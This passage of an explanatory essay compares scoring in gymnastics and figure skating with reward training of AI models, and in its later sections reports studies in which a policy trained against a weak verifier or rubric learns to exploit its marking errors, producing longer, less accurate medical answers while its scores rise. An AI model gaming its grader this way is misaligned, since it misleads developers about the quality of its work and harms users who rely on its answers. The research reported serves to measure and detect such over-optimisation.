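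| High bar | 5.50 | 5.70 | 9.21 | 8.88 | 8.18 |

Across the events other than vault, the median D-score rose by an average of 0.2 between 2006 and 2011, while the median E-score fell by 0.5. Leskošek and colleagues think the real rise in difficulty was larger. Officials give no credit for a skill done very badly, so a gymnast who attempts something too hard can lose points from both scores, and his D-score doesn't reflect the attempt.

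They also conclude that execution was losing influence on the result. One of their measures, the ratio of E-score to D-score, fell from about 1.8 to 1.5 in qualification and from about 1.6 to 1.3 in the finals. This is weak evidence. More than half of the fall in qualification came between 2005 and 2006, so its size depends heavily on the decision to subtract 4. As they point out, a ranking depends on how much scores vary between competitors, and on that measure the results are mixed. In 2011, difficulty varied more than execution on five of the six apparatus in qualification, but execution varied more on five of the six in the finals.

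The winners' scores are better evidence. In the 2005 finals, nobody had a higher E-score than the winner on his apparatus. In the 2011 finals, 23 per cent of performances had a higher E-score than the winner's, while only 7 per cent had a higher D-score. On parallel bars and high bar, five of the eight finalists in each final had higher E-scores than the champion. These 2011 figures come from one championship, but the share of performances with a higher E-score than the winner's had already reached 14 per cent in 2010.

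Among finalists, the correlation between difficulty and execution also fell, from 0.70 in 2005 to 0.15 in 2011. In 2005 the men with the hardest routines also tended to be the cleanest, though some of that may have been judges marking hard routines generously. By 2011 you could predict almost nothing about how clean a routine would be from how hard it was. Leskošek and colleagues think gymnasts had changed how they prepared, taking on the hardest routine they could do at a reasonable risk instead of perfecting one that was hard enough.

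### Did routines get worse, or judges stricter?

Most of the drop in E-scores from 2005 to 2006 probably came from a change in the rules. FIG raised the deduction from 0.2 to 0.3 for a medium error, from 0.3 to 0.5 for a large error, and from 0.5 to 0.8 for a fall, so the same routine would have scored lower in 2006 than in 2005.

The later drop is harder to explain. Leskošek and colleagues knew of no important change to the men's deductions between 2006 and 2011, except that the one for a fall rose again, to 1.0. That should barely affect a median, since most gymnasts don't fall. They suspect that judges had begun to take more deductions under much the same rules. The vault scores support this. The median D-score went down and the maximum stayed at 7.0, so harder vaults can't easily explain the lower execution marks.

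Women's scores show a similar pattern, but the role of the written rules is clearer. *Why the Vault Became Superior to Other Events in Women's Artistic Gymnastics* (He, Montez de Oca and Zhang) compares qualification scores across Olympic Games. Between 2008 and 2012, FIG cut the number of counted skills for women from ten to eight, and average D-scores fell by 0.3 to 0.6 on bars, beam and floor. E-scores fell by another 0.3 to 0.6, although they should have recovered if difficulty had been the main reason they were low. On vault, the average D-score stayed at 5.46 while the E-score fell from 9.15 to 8.65. The paper attributes the lower E-scores mainly to stricter deductions, including new ones for artistry on beam and floor and for landing outside a marked corridor on vault.

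In a 2010 American Gymnast column, *A fascinating look at scoring trends*, Thornton blamed judges for falling execution scores. The column listed the best execution score in each world or Olympic final since 2006. In four years, the best score fell from 9.6 to 8.866 on men's high bar and from 9.475 to 9.1 on women's floor. Thornton accepted that new landing deductions explained the drop on women's floor, but thought judges on other events had become afraid to give high scores, partly because FIG now expected them to be "walking protractors" who could measure the angle of a moving body by eye. But the best score on men's vault hardly changed, so judges had not become equally severe on every event.

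Judges had a reason to avoid giving a 10. Leskošek and colleagues quote a judge who gave the Chinese gymnast Xiao Qin a perfect 10 on pommel horse at the 2003 world championships. The judge had seen no errors but was tempted to deduct 0.1 because FIG allowed a judge's mark for a very strong routine to differ from the final score by only 0.2, which made 9.8 the safe choice. This happened three years before the open-ended code, so it helps explain why judges avoided 10 but not why their marks kept falling after 2006.

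The most direct way to separate the two explanations would be to have one panel mark a mix of videos of routines from 2006 and 2011, all under one code. Judges would recognise some of the gymnasts, but they would at least apply the same standard to both years. A simpler test is to count falls and steps on landing, which leave little room for opinion. If these stayed level while E-scores dropped, the judges had probably become stricter. A full list of deductions would be better still, but from 2009 FIG published only the panel's final E-score. It now also publishes each judge's E-score at its official competitions, but that still doesn't show what the judge deducted for. Re-marking is easier for developers of AI models because they can store a model's answers and mark them again later, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their reference panel.

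Execution marks also didn't match at least one experienced coach's opinion of the gymnastics. McCharles (2011), in *gymnastics Code of Points report card*, compared each apparatus with 2004. He thought high bar had declined the most, with reckless variations on a few release moves, and the European E-scores there had fallen sharply too. But he thought pommel horse had improved the most, and its E-scores had fallen almost as much.

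### The case for removing the limit

McCharles had expected the open-ended code to be "a complete disaster" and wrote five years later that he had been wrong. He still disliked much of what it produced, such as choppy beam routines, floor exercises with almost no choreography, and high-value leaps he found ugly. But he preferred the new routines on rings, parallel bars and pommel horse, and thought women's bars and both vaults were about as good as before.

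The old system often failed to separate finalists by difficulty. In the 2005 European apparatus finals, 22 of the 40 routines outside vault had a start value of 10, including all but one on rings. Judges could separate these men only by their mistakes. By 2011, the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of finalists' difficulty scores, averaged over the six apparatus, had roughly doubled, from 0.22 to 0.46 points. Leskošek and colleagues have no doubt that the new rules solved this problem, though they question what happened to execution.

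When most finalists reach the maximum, the score no longer measures differences in difficulty among the best gymnasts, the ones judges most need to tell apart. One can still prefer a sport in which the cleanest routine wins, and US college gymnastics has kept the 10.

Open-ended scoring also had an effect that FIG did not intend. In 2000, the average scores on the four women's apparatus were within about 0.2 of one another. By the Tokyo Olympics, the average on vault was about a point higher than on any other apparatus, which He and colleagues attribute to the open-ended code combined with a new, safer vaulting table. This gap has a limited effect on the all-around title because everyone in that competition vaults. Vault scores also varied the least of the four, so vault did the least to separate the gymnasts.

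### Rhythmic gymnastics removes its limit too

Rhythmic gymnasts perform to music with a hoop, ball, clubs or ribbon. Until 2018, their difficulty score could not exceed 10. In October 2017, FIG decided to remove this cap. In its instructions for the new code, quoted in The Ring Pivot's *Open ended system for rhythmic* (2017), FIG also called for limits on the number of elements in each category, larger execution deductions and a "reasonable balance" between execution and difficulty.

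The code that took effect on 1 February 2018, FIG's *RG CoP 2017-2020*, required at least one dance step combination and one apparatus difficulty but set no maximum for either. Apparatus difficulties are unusual ways of throwing, catching, rolling or otherwise handling the equipment. Other categories were limited: officials counted a gymnast's nine best jumps, balances and rotations, and at most five throws with rotations of the body underneath. A gymnast who had filled the limited categories could keep adding apparatus difficulties for as long as the music lasted.

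Scores rose far above the old maximum. When difficulty and execution were each worth up to 10, four routines could earn at most 80 points, and Margarita Mamun of Russia won the 2016 Olympic title with 76.483. Linoy Ashram of Israel won in Tokyo in 2021 with 107.800, an average of 26.95 per routine. Execution still counted for no more than 10, so her difficulty scores must have averaged at least 16.95.

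FIG then restricted the number of elements without bringing back a maximum score. Under FIG's *RG Code 2022-2024*, only the first 20 apparatus difficulties counted. A routine lasts at most 90 seconds, so even this limit allowed one every four and a half seconds, which suggests how crowded routines had become. FIG's *Rhythmic Gymnastics Code of Points 2025-2028* (2024) reduced the numbers again:

| Most that can count in one routine | 2018 code | 2022–2024 | 2025–2028 |
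|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps, balances and rotations | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Throws with rotations underneath | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Apparatus difficulties | no limit | 20 | 15 |

Officials count apparatus difficulties in the order the gymnast performs them, rather than picking the best. This removes the reason to attempt 25 in the hope that 15 succeed, since a failed or low-scoring one early on takes up one of the counted places. Officials still pick the best jumps, balances and rotations, so a gymnast can include a spare one of those.

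FIG also took dance steps out of the difficulty score in 2022, and artistry now has its own score, with faults deducted from 10. These changes did not bring difficulty back to its old level. Darja Varfolomeev of Germany won the Paris Olympics in 2024 with 142.850. Even with perfect 10s for artistry and execution in all four routines, she would have needed an average difficulty score of 15.7 to reach that total. In the 2025 code, FIG called another redesign premature, because the effects of the 2022 changes were only starting to settle. It aimed instead to correct known problems, simplify judging and give athletes a better chance of a healthy career.

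### The 2025–2028 codes for artistic gymnastics

FIG changed little for women. Most skill values stayed the same, according to FIG's summary, quoted in Gymnastics Coaching's *FIG Women’s Gymnastics Code changes*. FIG refined its definition of artistry on beam and floor, and added a 0.2 bonus for gymnasts who perform one vault with a forward somersault and one with a backward somersault. Rick Mc reports in *FIG Women’s Code changes* that Donatella Sacchi, president of the women's technical committee, said leaving the main rules alone gives gymnasts a chance to stay in the sport longer.

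The men's code cut the number of counted skills from ten to eight, sixteen years after the women's code did. FIG gave athletes' health and safety as the reason, according to EssentiallySports' *Fans Angered as Men’s Gymnastics Future Does Not Look Good*. With fewer counted skills, gymnasts have less to train and fewer chances to make errors. The new dismount rule works against this by increasing the reward for harder dismounts. Gymnastics Coaching's *FIG Men’s Gymnastics Code changes* (2025) explains that any dismount of D or above previously earned the same 0.5 in group credit, so moving from a D to an F gained 0.2. Group credit now equals the dismount's value, so the same change gains 0.4.

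The new landing bonus shifts the incentive back towards clean execution, but only slightly. A D dismount without a step is worth 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9, and an E dismount with one small step is worth the same (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.1). An F dismount with the same small step is worth 0.2 more than either.

Inside Gymnastics' *Breaking Down the 2028 Men's Code of Points* expected the cut to eight skills to lower scores overall, even if gymnasts changed nothing. A gymnast whose two lowest counted skills were Cs, for example, loses 0.6. Women's scoring changed in a similar way in 2017, when FIG removed a requirement worth 0.5. Balance Beam Situation's *2017-2020 Code of Points* (2016) predicted that leading gymnasts would keep the same routines and get used to lower D-scores. At the next Olympics, average D-scores on bars, beam and floor were 0.4 to 0.5 lower. A drop in men's totals after 2025 therefore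 wouldn't show that their routines had become easier, and a higher E-score might only mean that they were doing fewer skills.

The men's technical committee said in FIG's August 2025 newsletter, *MAG NLT#01*, that it was pleased with performances under the new code and that feedback on the cut had been "mainly positive", but it gave no scores. American gymnasts, including Fred Richard, were unhappy with the code as a whole, according to EssentiallySports' *Fred Richard and Co. Call Out FIG Over Sudden Change That Blindsided*.

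The committee had more trouble with floor exercise, where it wanted something other than "endless tumbling passes". The new code required a balance on one leg, which drew consistent complaints, so the committee let gymnasts substitute a jump or leap from a list. It also found that men were performing poor transitions in the corners or repeating the same one in every corner. It responded with a small deduction for simply stepping through a corner and, from January 2026, a 0.3 penalty for repeating a transition. Officials can spot a repeated transition much more easily than they can judge whether the transitions create the "harmonious rhythm" the committee wanted.

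## Do rising scores mean better performances?

A score can rise from one season to the next because competitors perform better, because officials give more points for the same performance, or because competitors rearrange what they do around the points. Often more than one cause is at work. Gymnastics had the reverse problem after 2006, when falling E-scores could mean worse routines or stricter judges. Different evidence points to each cause:

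| Cause | Example | Evidence that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Better performance | A skater lands her triple loop more cleanly | People who don't add up the same points also see an improvement |
| More points for the same performance | The ISU raises a value, or a judge overlooks a hop | One recording gets different totals under the old and new values, or from a stricter judge |
| Performance reshaped towards the points | A skater moves all her jumps into the bonus period | Rewarded items increase while other qualities stay level or get worse |

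Changes in point values are the easiest to measure. The 2022 change to jump sequences raised the base value of a quad toe loop followed by a double Axel from 10.24 points to 12.80, so a skater who repeated the same jumps exactly would gain 2.56 points.

Average marks in skating have not risen steadily. Liu and Shen split their ten seasons of scores by Olympic cycle, and the mean component mark rose from 6.37 before Pyeongchang to 6.61 before Beijing, then fell to 6.47 before Milan. The mean grade of execution also fell between the last two cycles, which used the same scale, from 0.72 to 0.47. If judges had simply become more generous every year, both figures should have kept rising. The pandemic may explain part of the higher marks before Beijing, because it cancelled a season of junior events and juniors tend to get lower marks.

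The highest score for one segment did rise, from 223 in the first period to 225 in the second and 238 in the third, when Ilia Malinin did his seven quads. Every type of quad had a lower base value by then than in 2017-18, so higher base values don't explain his record. He was doing something harder than anyone had done before, and he had also filled his programme with the elements that earn the most points. The same jumps count as both improvement and reshaping, so the two are hard to separate here.

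### Perfect 10s in US college gymnastics

Women's college gymnastics in the United States kept 10 as the maximum score after the international federation dropped it. A routine that meets the content requirements starts at 10, and harder skills beyond those requirements add nothing. Judges then deduct for faults, usually at least 0.05 each, and in the regular season a gymnast's score is the average of two judges' marks. Since no score can exceed 10, the number of perfect scores is a rough measure of how much scores have bunched near the maximum.

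| Season | Perfect 10s |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 98 |
| 2005 | 18 |
| 2011 | 2 |
| 2021 | 31 |
| 2022 | 71 |
| 2023 | 84 |
| 2024 | 87 |
| 2025 | about 44 |
| 2026 | 30 |

The counts for 2004 and 2005 come from EssentiallySports, the count for 2011 from College Gym News' *Decade Retrospective*, those for 2021 to 2023 from FanSided's *How the perfect 10 is breaking college gymnastics* (2023), and the total for 2024 from Just Women's Sports. Hammerstrom (2026), in *Data Deep Dive*, counted 30 in 2026 and called it a 32 per cent drop, which implies about 44 in 2025. The pandemic reduced the number of meets in 2021, so the jump in 2022 is somewhat smaller than it looks.

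The gymnasts could not have got so much worse in one year, so the fall from 98 to 18 must have come from a change in the judging or the rules. The rise after 2021 is harder to explain, because there is evidence for all three causes.

Better gymnasts did join college teams after 2021, when college athletes were first allowed to earn money from their name and image. Olympic champions such as Sunisa Lee and Jade Carey no longer had to choose between endorsements and a college team. But FanSided found that 43 teams, more than half of those competing, had broken an apparatus or team record within a year, and most of those 43 had no Olympian or other international gymnast.

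Coaches had also shortened floor routines. Most used to have three tumbling passes, but by 2023 most of the top gymnasts did two, because coaches had found ways to reach a start value of 10 with fewer skills. Fewer passes give judges fewer chances to deduct, and a clean short routine can score 10 just as a clean long one can. On balance beam, the former Olympian Kathy Johnson Clarke thought the event was going "backwards" because coaches would not let gymnasts take chances. *Too perfect?*, a 2023 Associated Press report by Graves, quotes her summary of their advice, "Don't do more than you need to". Colleges do have a good reason to keep routines short, since gymnasts compete about a dozen times in three months and easier routines protect their health.

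As for leniency, Carey received a 10 in January 2023 for a vault despite a visible hop. Rhiannon Franck, a former college judge, told FanSided that at her first college meet she gave a routine about 9.4 while the other judge gave it 9.8. When they conferred, the other judge said that maybe she did judge college meets more leniently. Judges had to confer whenever their marks were more than 0.2 apart, which put pressure on the stricter judge to raise their mark. Coaches also rated judges anonymously, and some admitted to marking down those who gave their gymnasts low scores.

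### How leniency crowds marks near a ceiling

Some judges took only 0.025 off for a small fault that called for a 0.05 deduction. Under the proper deduction, a gymnast with one such fault scores 9.95 and a gymnast with four such faults scores 9.80. Halving the deductions raises these scores to 9.975 and 9.90. The weaker routine gains more because it had more deductions, so the gap between the gymnasts shrinks from 0.15 to 0.075.

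Franck found something similar when she re-marked routines from the Tennessee Collegiate Classic of January 2024, where all seven teams set records. These are the six floor routines of one team, Lindenwood, with her marks as published by College Gym News:

| Panel's score | Franck's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 9.975 | 9.95 | 0.025 |
| 9.925 | 9.85 | 0.075 |
| 9.85 | 9.20 | 0.65 |
| 9.825 | 9.65 | 0.175 |
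| 9.725 | 9.55 | 0.175 |
| 9.70 | 9.50 | 0.20 |

The panel's scores for the six routines spanned 0.275 points, while Franck's spanned 0.75. They agreed closely on the two best routines. They disagreed most about a routine with a large hop and a step after a double back somersault, which the panel placed third and Franck placed last. Because both marked the same routines, better gymnastics can't explain the gap. But Franck openly criticized this meet, knew the original scores, and worked from whatever videos teams and fans had posted. A fairer test would have several judges mark the videos without knowing the results.

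Franck also reviewed the six perfect 10s of January 2026 for College Gym News' *Judge's Inquiry* (2026) and considered only one of them flawless. In three of the other five she found a single fault worth 0.05, the smallest deduction a judge can properly take. Others were too high by much more, including a vault with six faults, although she said she would have missed some of what happened on the table if she had been watching live.

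Level 10 club gymnasts are a useful comparison for college gymnasts, because most colleges recruit from level 10 and it uses nearly the same code. College Gym News' *Data Deep Dive* (2025) found that the median level 10 score was the same in 2015 and 2025 on vault and floor, and had changed by only 0.025 on bars and beam. Scores at the 99th percentile rose on every event, with most of the increase between 2018 and 2023. If judges had become more lenient with everyone, the median should have risen too. The pattern could mean that the best gymnasts improved or that judges became more generous only to them, and the percentiles can't distinguish between these explanations.

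### An attempt to judge the judges

In 2024 the college coaches' association, the WCGA, set up a panel called the SCORE Board to check judges' accuracy. One trigger was a February 2023 vault by Florida's Chloi Clark, which a judge scored 9.95, the maximum for that vault, despite an obvious landing fault. College Gym News' *Everything We Know About the New Judges Evaluation System* (2024) describes an eight-member board that would re-mark videos, and a ranking of judges that could help decide who worked at the championships. The association had wanted the board to review every routine, but it couldn't afford to review the 20,000 to 30,000 performed each season.

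The board therefore took a sample each weekend. Two members set a target score, and a judge earned five points for coming within 0.05 of it and one point for missing by more than 0.2, according to College Gym News' *WCGA Releases SCORE Board Details* (2025). Scores fell at once. King and Hammerstrom (2025) counted two perfect 10s in January 2025, down from 20 in January 2024. Over the first six weeks, the share of floor scores at 9.9 or above fell from over 15 per cent to 9 per cent.

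The code also changed that year, making it harder for a gymnast to start from 10 on floor with only two tumbling passes, which may explain some of the drop on floor. Vault has no tumbling passes, yet it had no 10s in the first six weeks, which suggests stricter judging. The board may not be the only cause of that strictness, because the committee that trains college judges had separately asked for larger deductions on vault.

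One conference refused to take part in the board's scheme, as GymCastic's *The Gymnastics East Conference Opts Out of The SCORE Board Judging Pilot Program* (2025) reported, and the association reduced the scheme to a pilot that gave judges no feedback and had no effect on championship assignments. High scores became more common again after the first part of the season, but King and Hammerstrom's *Data Deep Dive* (2025) found that they were still clearly less common over the whole regular season than in 2024. On floor, the share of scores that reached 9.9 fell from 20 per cent to 12 per cent.

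Hammerstrom reports that the association closed the board late in the 2025 season and did not use it in 2026. If only fear of the board had been holding scores down, they should have risen again. They did in January 2026, which had six perfect 10s and an average more than 0.05 higher than in January 2025. But April's average was more than 0.1 lower than in April 2025, and the full season had fewer 10s than 2025.

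Other rules had changed by then. Either judge could call a conference, where previously only the head judge could. For scores of 9.8 and above, the regular-season limit on the gap between two judges was 0.10, according to *NCAA Reference Cards* (2025) from the judges' association, NAWGJ. Under the 0.2 limit that FanSided described in 2023, a 10 and a 9.85 for the same routine could both stand. A tighter limit requires judges to discuss smaller gaps, but the lenient judge may not be the one who changes their score.

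Teams also had less to gain from generous home judges, because the national ranking now counted every away score but at most the five lowest home scores (College Gym News, 2025). With so many changes in two years, nobody can say how much the board achieved.

Judges can also become stricter without new rules. The best gymnasts in the country competed at the 2024 national championships, only three months after the Tennessee meet, and none scored a perfect 10. Franck suggests in College Gym News' *What Got Worse and What Got Better With Judging in 2024* (2024) that the six judges there were less afraid of being too harsh because the highest and lowest marks don't count.

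### Over-optimisation in AI before rubrics

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, reports an early and influential test of whether higher rewards mean better answers. Human ratings were too expensive for so many answers, so the researchers treated one large reward model as the true judge. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, to imitate it, then optimised answers against the proxies.

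The proxy score kept rising. The true score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one the proxy liked best, the gain in the true score followed this curve:

$$\text{gain in true score} = d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the original model would typically write (the square root of the KL divergence). The constant $\alpha$ reflects how much selection helps at first, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The gain is largest at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the curve was $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, which also rises and then falls. Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the true score dropped.

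A rubric is more explicit than these reward models, which might make it harder to exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this in May 2026.

### Training against a weak verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. In each subject, they trained the model once with a weak verifier and once with a strong one, keeping everything else the same. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, matched the majority verdict of a reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, matched it on 92 per cent in both subjects.

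To see what the policy was learning, they compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart on 300 test questions per subject. They looked only at criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit, and asked how many of these credits were wrong:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

Suppose an answer gains credit for criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and all three panel models reject the last two. The exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50 per cent. The measure is conservative because credit counts as wrong only if all three models reject it.

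| Training run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak verifier | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak verifier | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong verifier | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong verifier | stayed between 19% and 28% |

A rising rate doesn't by itself prove that the policy was getting worse, because mistakes will form a larger share of whatever is new as the policy runs out of real improvements to make. But the panel's scores also stopped improving. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's average reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak verifier's reward kept rising almost to the end.

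Results were similar on HealthBench, which was not used in training. With the weak verifier, the policy's score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 per cent by step 200, then fell to 27.7, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong verifier, it reached 31.9 per cent and stayed close to that. Exploitation under the weak verifier rose about as much in two larger versions of the policy, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

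Most of the wrongly given credits were ordinary marking errors. Mahmoud and colleagues had another model sort 53,447 of them. In 36 per cent, the criterion required several things and the answer contained only some. In 35 per cent, the verifier gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated, and in the remaining 29 per cent it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both.

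They also gave the untrained model the rubric in its prompt. The panel then scored it 0.75 in medicine, about twice the trained policy's highest score without the rubric. So the model could already write much of what the rubrics asked for, and training got it to do only part of this without seeing them.

This led to a way to monitor training without a panel. Mahmoud and colleagues have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are without it. This gap narrows as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. Under the weak verifier, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

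### When the verifier is right and the answer is worse

Using a strong verifier solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 questions from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B and from the original model. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of the questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it.

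The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

In sporting terms this is reshaping, because the policy got better at what the rubric mostly rewarded and worse at almost everything else. Its answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

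Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the rubrics reward. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6 per cent went to avoiding errors or other unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The share rose most for criteria on safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, although the judges without a rubric did not think the answers had become safer.

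Under such a rubric, adding a doubtful sentence raises the expected score. A sentence with an even chance of meeting a 4-point criterion gains 2 points on average, and it usually loses none if it turns out to be false. Elite gymnasts, by contrast, gain nothing from a skill beyond the eight that count, and judges still deduct for faults in it.

College gymnastics relies on deductions even more heavily, and coaches responded by cutting tumbling passes, which made routines shorter. Mahmoud and colleagues don't discuss sport, but their result fits this pattern, since a rubric that mostly rewards what an answer includes produced longer answers. Adding penalties to an AI rubric might therefore lead a model to answer more carefully, or just to leave out anything difficult.

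The judging instructions may have exaggerated how much worse the trained model's answers were. Judges working without a rubric were told to score a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. They were also asked to rate conciseness, so they were primed to penalise the length that training had encouraged.

The factual scale is also a problem because it is based on the number of false claims, so an answer with twice as many claims and the same error rate gets a lower mark. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers meeting more inclusion criteria contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims barely changed. A patient might still prefer the shorter answer, since one wrong dose among twenty correct facts can do harm, but the lower rating doesn't mean that the model's individual claims had become less reliable.

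The result was also weaker on HealthBench questions, where doctors wrote the rubrics and 22.5 per cent of the weight goes to avoiding something. There the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and judges with and without the rubric agreed on the better answer in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent. This fits the explanation about missing penalties but doesn't prove it, because the questions were different too. A direct test would train the same policy twice on the same questions, once with more weight on avoiding errors.

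No doctor compared the original and trained models' answers. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the judges against human experts, but used older answers from GPT-4 models. On a scale that gives equal weight to passes and fails, the panel models scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with medical experts, the strong verifier 80 and the weak verifier 76. The gap between the two verifiers is much smaller than the exploitation rates suggest. Training may have magnified a modest difference by steering the policy towards the weak verifier's mistakes, or the strong verifier and the panel may share mistakes that human experts would catch.

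The policies were also small, and each configuration was trained only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The contrast between weak and strong verifiers is the best-supported result, because it appeared in both subjects and in the separate HealthBench scores.

### Telling excellent answers from very good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Chasing the Tail* (2025; presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026) that scoring mistakes at the top of the scale do the most damage. Training makes poor answers rare, so ranking them correctly soon matters little. The policy increasingly produces answers that score near the maximum, and if the reward doesn't separate the excellent ones from the very good, further training has no reliable signal.

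In college gymnastics, a routine that deserved 9.65 and one that deserved 9.85 could both get a 9.9. A rubric similarly can't distinguish between answers that meet every criterion. To address this, Zhang and colleagues collect strong answers from a variety of models, have a language model identify what makes one better than another, and add those differences to the rubric as new criteria. In their experiments, rubrics refined this way remained more effective as training continued.

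Comparing two answers can also produce a new criterion that rewards leaving something out, if the better answer is shorter or lacks a false claim that the other makes. But this depends on whether the model comparing them detects that advantage, and a model that is biased toward long answers would add still more criteria for things to include.

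## When does a scoring rule reward taking a risk?

A risky element pays when its average score, failures included, beats the score of a safe one. Call the safe score T, the score for a successful risk S, the score for a failed one F, and the chance of success p. The risk pays on average when pS + (1 − p)F is greater than T. Solving for p gives the break-even chance:

$$p^*=\frac{T-F}{S-F}$$

Suppose a skater can rely on 6 points from a triple jump, and a quad would earn her 12 points if she lands it and 4 if she falls. Then p* is (6 − 4)/(12 − 4), or 25 per cent, so attempting the quad raises her average score if she lands it more than a quarter of the time. If a fallen quad earned 7 points, attempting it would raise her score even if she never landed one. If a landed quad earned no more than the triple, attempting it would never raise her average score. Before 2006, gymnasts whose routines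 already started from 10 were in that position.

### A fallen quad used to beat a perfect triple

In the ISU's table for 2017-18, a quad Lutz had a base value of 13.6 points. A skater who completed all four rotations and then fell lost 4.0 for the worst possible grade of execution and another 1.0 for the fall, which left 8.6. A clean triple Lutz with no extra points for execution earned 6.0. With the top grade from every judge it earned 8.1, still less than the quad with a fall.

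Since 2018-19, the lowest grade has removed half of a jump's base value. Nika Egadze of Georgia fell on a quad Lutz in Milan and, according to the ISU's score sheet, received 11.50 − 5.75 for the jump and lost another 1.00 from his total, for a net 4.75. A plain triple Lutz is worth 5.90, so p*, the break-even chance of landing the quad, is (5.90 − 4.75)/(11.50 − 4.75), or 17 per cent.

The same sum for the other quads, always with a plain triple Lutz as the safe choice, gives these break-even chances:

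| Jump | 2017-18 | 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|
| Quad Lutz | always pays | 17% |
| Quad flip | always pays | 22% |
| Quad loop | always pays | 26% |
| Quad Salchow | 10% | 35% |
| Quad toe loop | 14% | 37% |

The reform introduced a real penalty for falling, but the break-even chances of landing a jump are low for something skaters practise every day. They rise a little for a skater with good technique. If she would earn +2 on either jump, she breaks even on a quad Lutz by landing it 26 per cent of the time.

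The break-even chance for a quad Lutz is still 17 per cent in 2026-27, since neither Lutz has changed in value and a fall still loses half the base value plus a point. The break-even chance is higher for a skater who expects to under-rotate the jump as well as fall. At a junior event in September 2026, according to the ISU's score sheet, Shun Uemura of Japan fell on a quad Salchow that the technical panel judged short of rotation, which cut its base value to 7.76. After the grade and the fall he had 2.88 points left. A skater who expects to fail that way needs a 44 per cent chance of success to break even, compared with 35 per cent for one who falls after full rotation.

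### How often quads succeed

The top 18 men in the Milan free skate did 50 quads between them and fell on seven, by a count from the ISU's score sheet. Of the 36 quads outside a combination, 26 (72 per cent) earned more than the 5.90 points of a plain triple Lutz. That success rate is above the thresholds of 17 to 37 per cent.

Those 36 quads earned an average of 9.57 points, even after a one-point deduction for each fall. That is more than the 8.85 points a triple Lutz earns with +5 from every judge, which is the most a triple Lutz can earn.

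This average makes the quad look somewhat better than it is. Skaters choose the quads they are good at, and the count leaves out jumps they planned as quads but opened out of early, which skaters call popping. Including the three that Ilia Malinin popped lowers the average to 8.90. Other men may have popped quads too, but the score sheet wouldn't show it, since it records only what a skater did.

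### Malinin's free skate in Milan

Malinin had a five-point lead after the short program, according to ISU's *Malinin skates to five-point lead in spectacular Men's Short Program* (2026). He then faltered on four of seven planned quads and dropped to eighth overall, as U.S. Figure Skating's *Malinin Finishes Eighth in Olympic Debut* (2026) reported. The order of his jumps in Milan matches his programme at the Grand Prix Final two months earlier, for which the ISU's score sheet lists all seven quads, so the two can be compared jump by jump:

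| Jump element in December 2025 | Score | What he did in Milan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quad flip | 14.77 | Quad flip | 15.71 |
| Quad Axel | 16.96 | Single Axel | 1.04 |
| Quad Lutz | 15.77 | Quad Lutz | 15.61 |
| Quad loop | 13.65 | Double loop | 1.77 |
| Quad Lutz, Euler, triple flip | 23.63 | Quad Lutz, fall | 3.11 |
| Quad toe loop, triple toe loop | 17.92 | Quad toe loop, Euler, triple flip | 19.54 |
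| Quad Salchow, triple Axel | 22.38 | Double Salchow, fall | 0.78 |

The jumps came to 125.08 points in December and 57.56 in Milan, before the two points off for falls.

A skater who pops a jump, completing fewer rotations than planned, loses far more points than one who falls after full rotation. A quad Axel has a base value of 12.50 and a triple Axel 8.00. If the only danger were a fall after full rotation, attempting the quad would score more on average than landing a triple as long as the chance of success was above 38 per cent. If failure instead meant a single Axel worth 1.04, the threshold would rise to 61 per cent.

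A failed jump can also prevent a skater from completing the rest of a combination. When Malinin fell on his second quad Lutz, he couldn't attach the Euler and triple flip. The rules then treated the Lutz as a repeat and cut its value to 70 per cent. He recovered part of the loss by adding the missing jumps to his quad toe loop.

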